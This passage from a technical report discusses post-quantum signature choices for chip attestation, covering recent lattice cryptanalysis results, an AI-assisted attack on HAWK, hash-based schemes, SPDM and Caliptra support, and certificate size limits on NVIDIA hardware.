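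Lattice schemes are compact, but recent results have raised questions about them. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems far faster than expected on very large lattices with a special structure. ML-DSA, Falcon and the schemes that combine lattice signatures all use lattices with that structure.

The attack is nowhere near practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-DSA. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that the speedup appears only at sizes far beyond those in the standards, and advises users of ML-DSA and Falcon to change nothing for now. However, the review group expects the attack to improve,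 and recommends choosing the highest security level that an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making them easy to replace.

Newer schemes carry more risk. HAWK, a candidate for standardisation, has shorter signatures than Falcon. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using an AI model found an attack that significantly weakens it. A chip maker that had built HAWK into read-only memory could not have repaired those chips.

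Hash-based signatures need the fewest assumptions, and a chip already relies on a hash function for its measurements. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan* (2026), Buterin supported a hash-based plan for Ethereum in October 2026 but left open the use of lattices later. Proof-friendly hashes such as Poseidon have had much less scrutiny than SHA-2, so the full Ethereum design is slightly less conservative than it sounds.

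For a chip, it is probably best to implement a standard scheme such as ML-DSA in hardware for the permanent identity and the aggregate signature scheme in updatable firmware. If researchers weaken the aggregate scheme, the chip can generate a new key and register it using its permanent identity. The counter for one-time keys still needs protected memory, which the designer has to include from the start.

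### Support in SPDM and in hardware

SPDM has supported ML-DSA and SLH-DSA since version 1.4, which DMTF released in 2025. Both are single-signer schemes, and neither requires the signer to keep a counter. A chip that answered with leanSig or Chipmunk signatures would need an extension to SPDM, as it would for BLS.

Hardware designs are beginning to support post-quantum signatures. Caliptra is an open-source security block for data-centre chips that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped to develop, and its version 2.0 includes a circuit for ML-DSA. This doesn't help chips already in data centres, such as the H100 with its SPDM 1.1 reports.

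Software formats would also have to change. A report with 64 full-length measurements and an ML-DSA-65 signature would take about 6.4 kB, which fits into NVIDIA's 8,192-byte buffer. But a chain of five certificates with ML-DSA-65 keys and signatures would take at least 26 kB, and its buffer holds only 5,120 bytes. Registering keys in advance would therefore save about 2.6 GB per round on the example cluster, compared with at most 512 MB today.

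Owners of existing chips could prepare for the change if the manufacturer can update the signing firmware. Each chip would generate a post-quantum key and sign it with its ECDSA key while ECDSA is still safe. A verifier that recorded the new keys at registration could keep using them even if somebody broke ECDSA later. This protects the chip's identity but not its start-up process, so an attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signature on firmware might still load software that misuses the new key.
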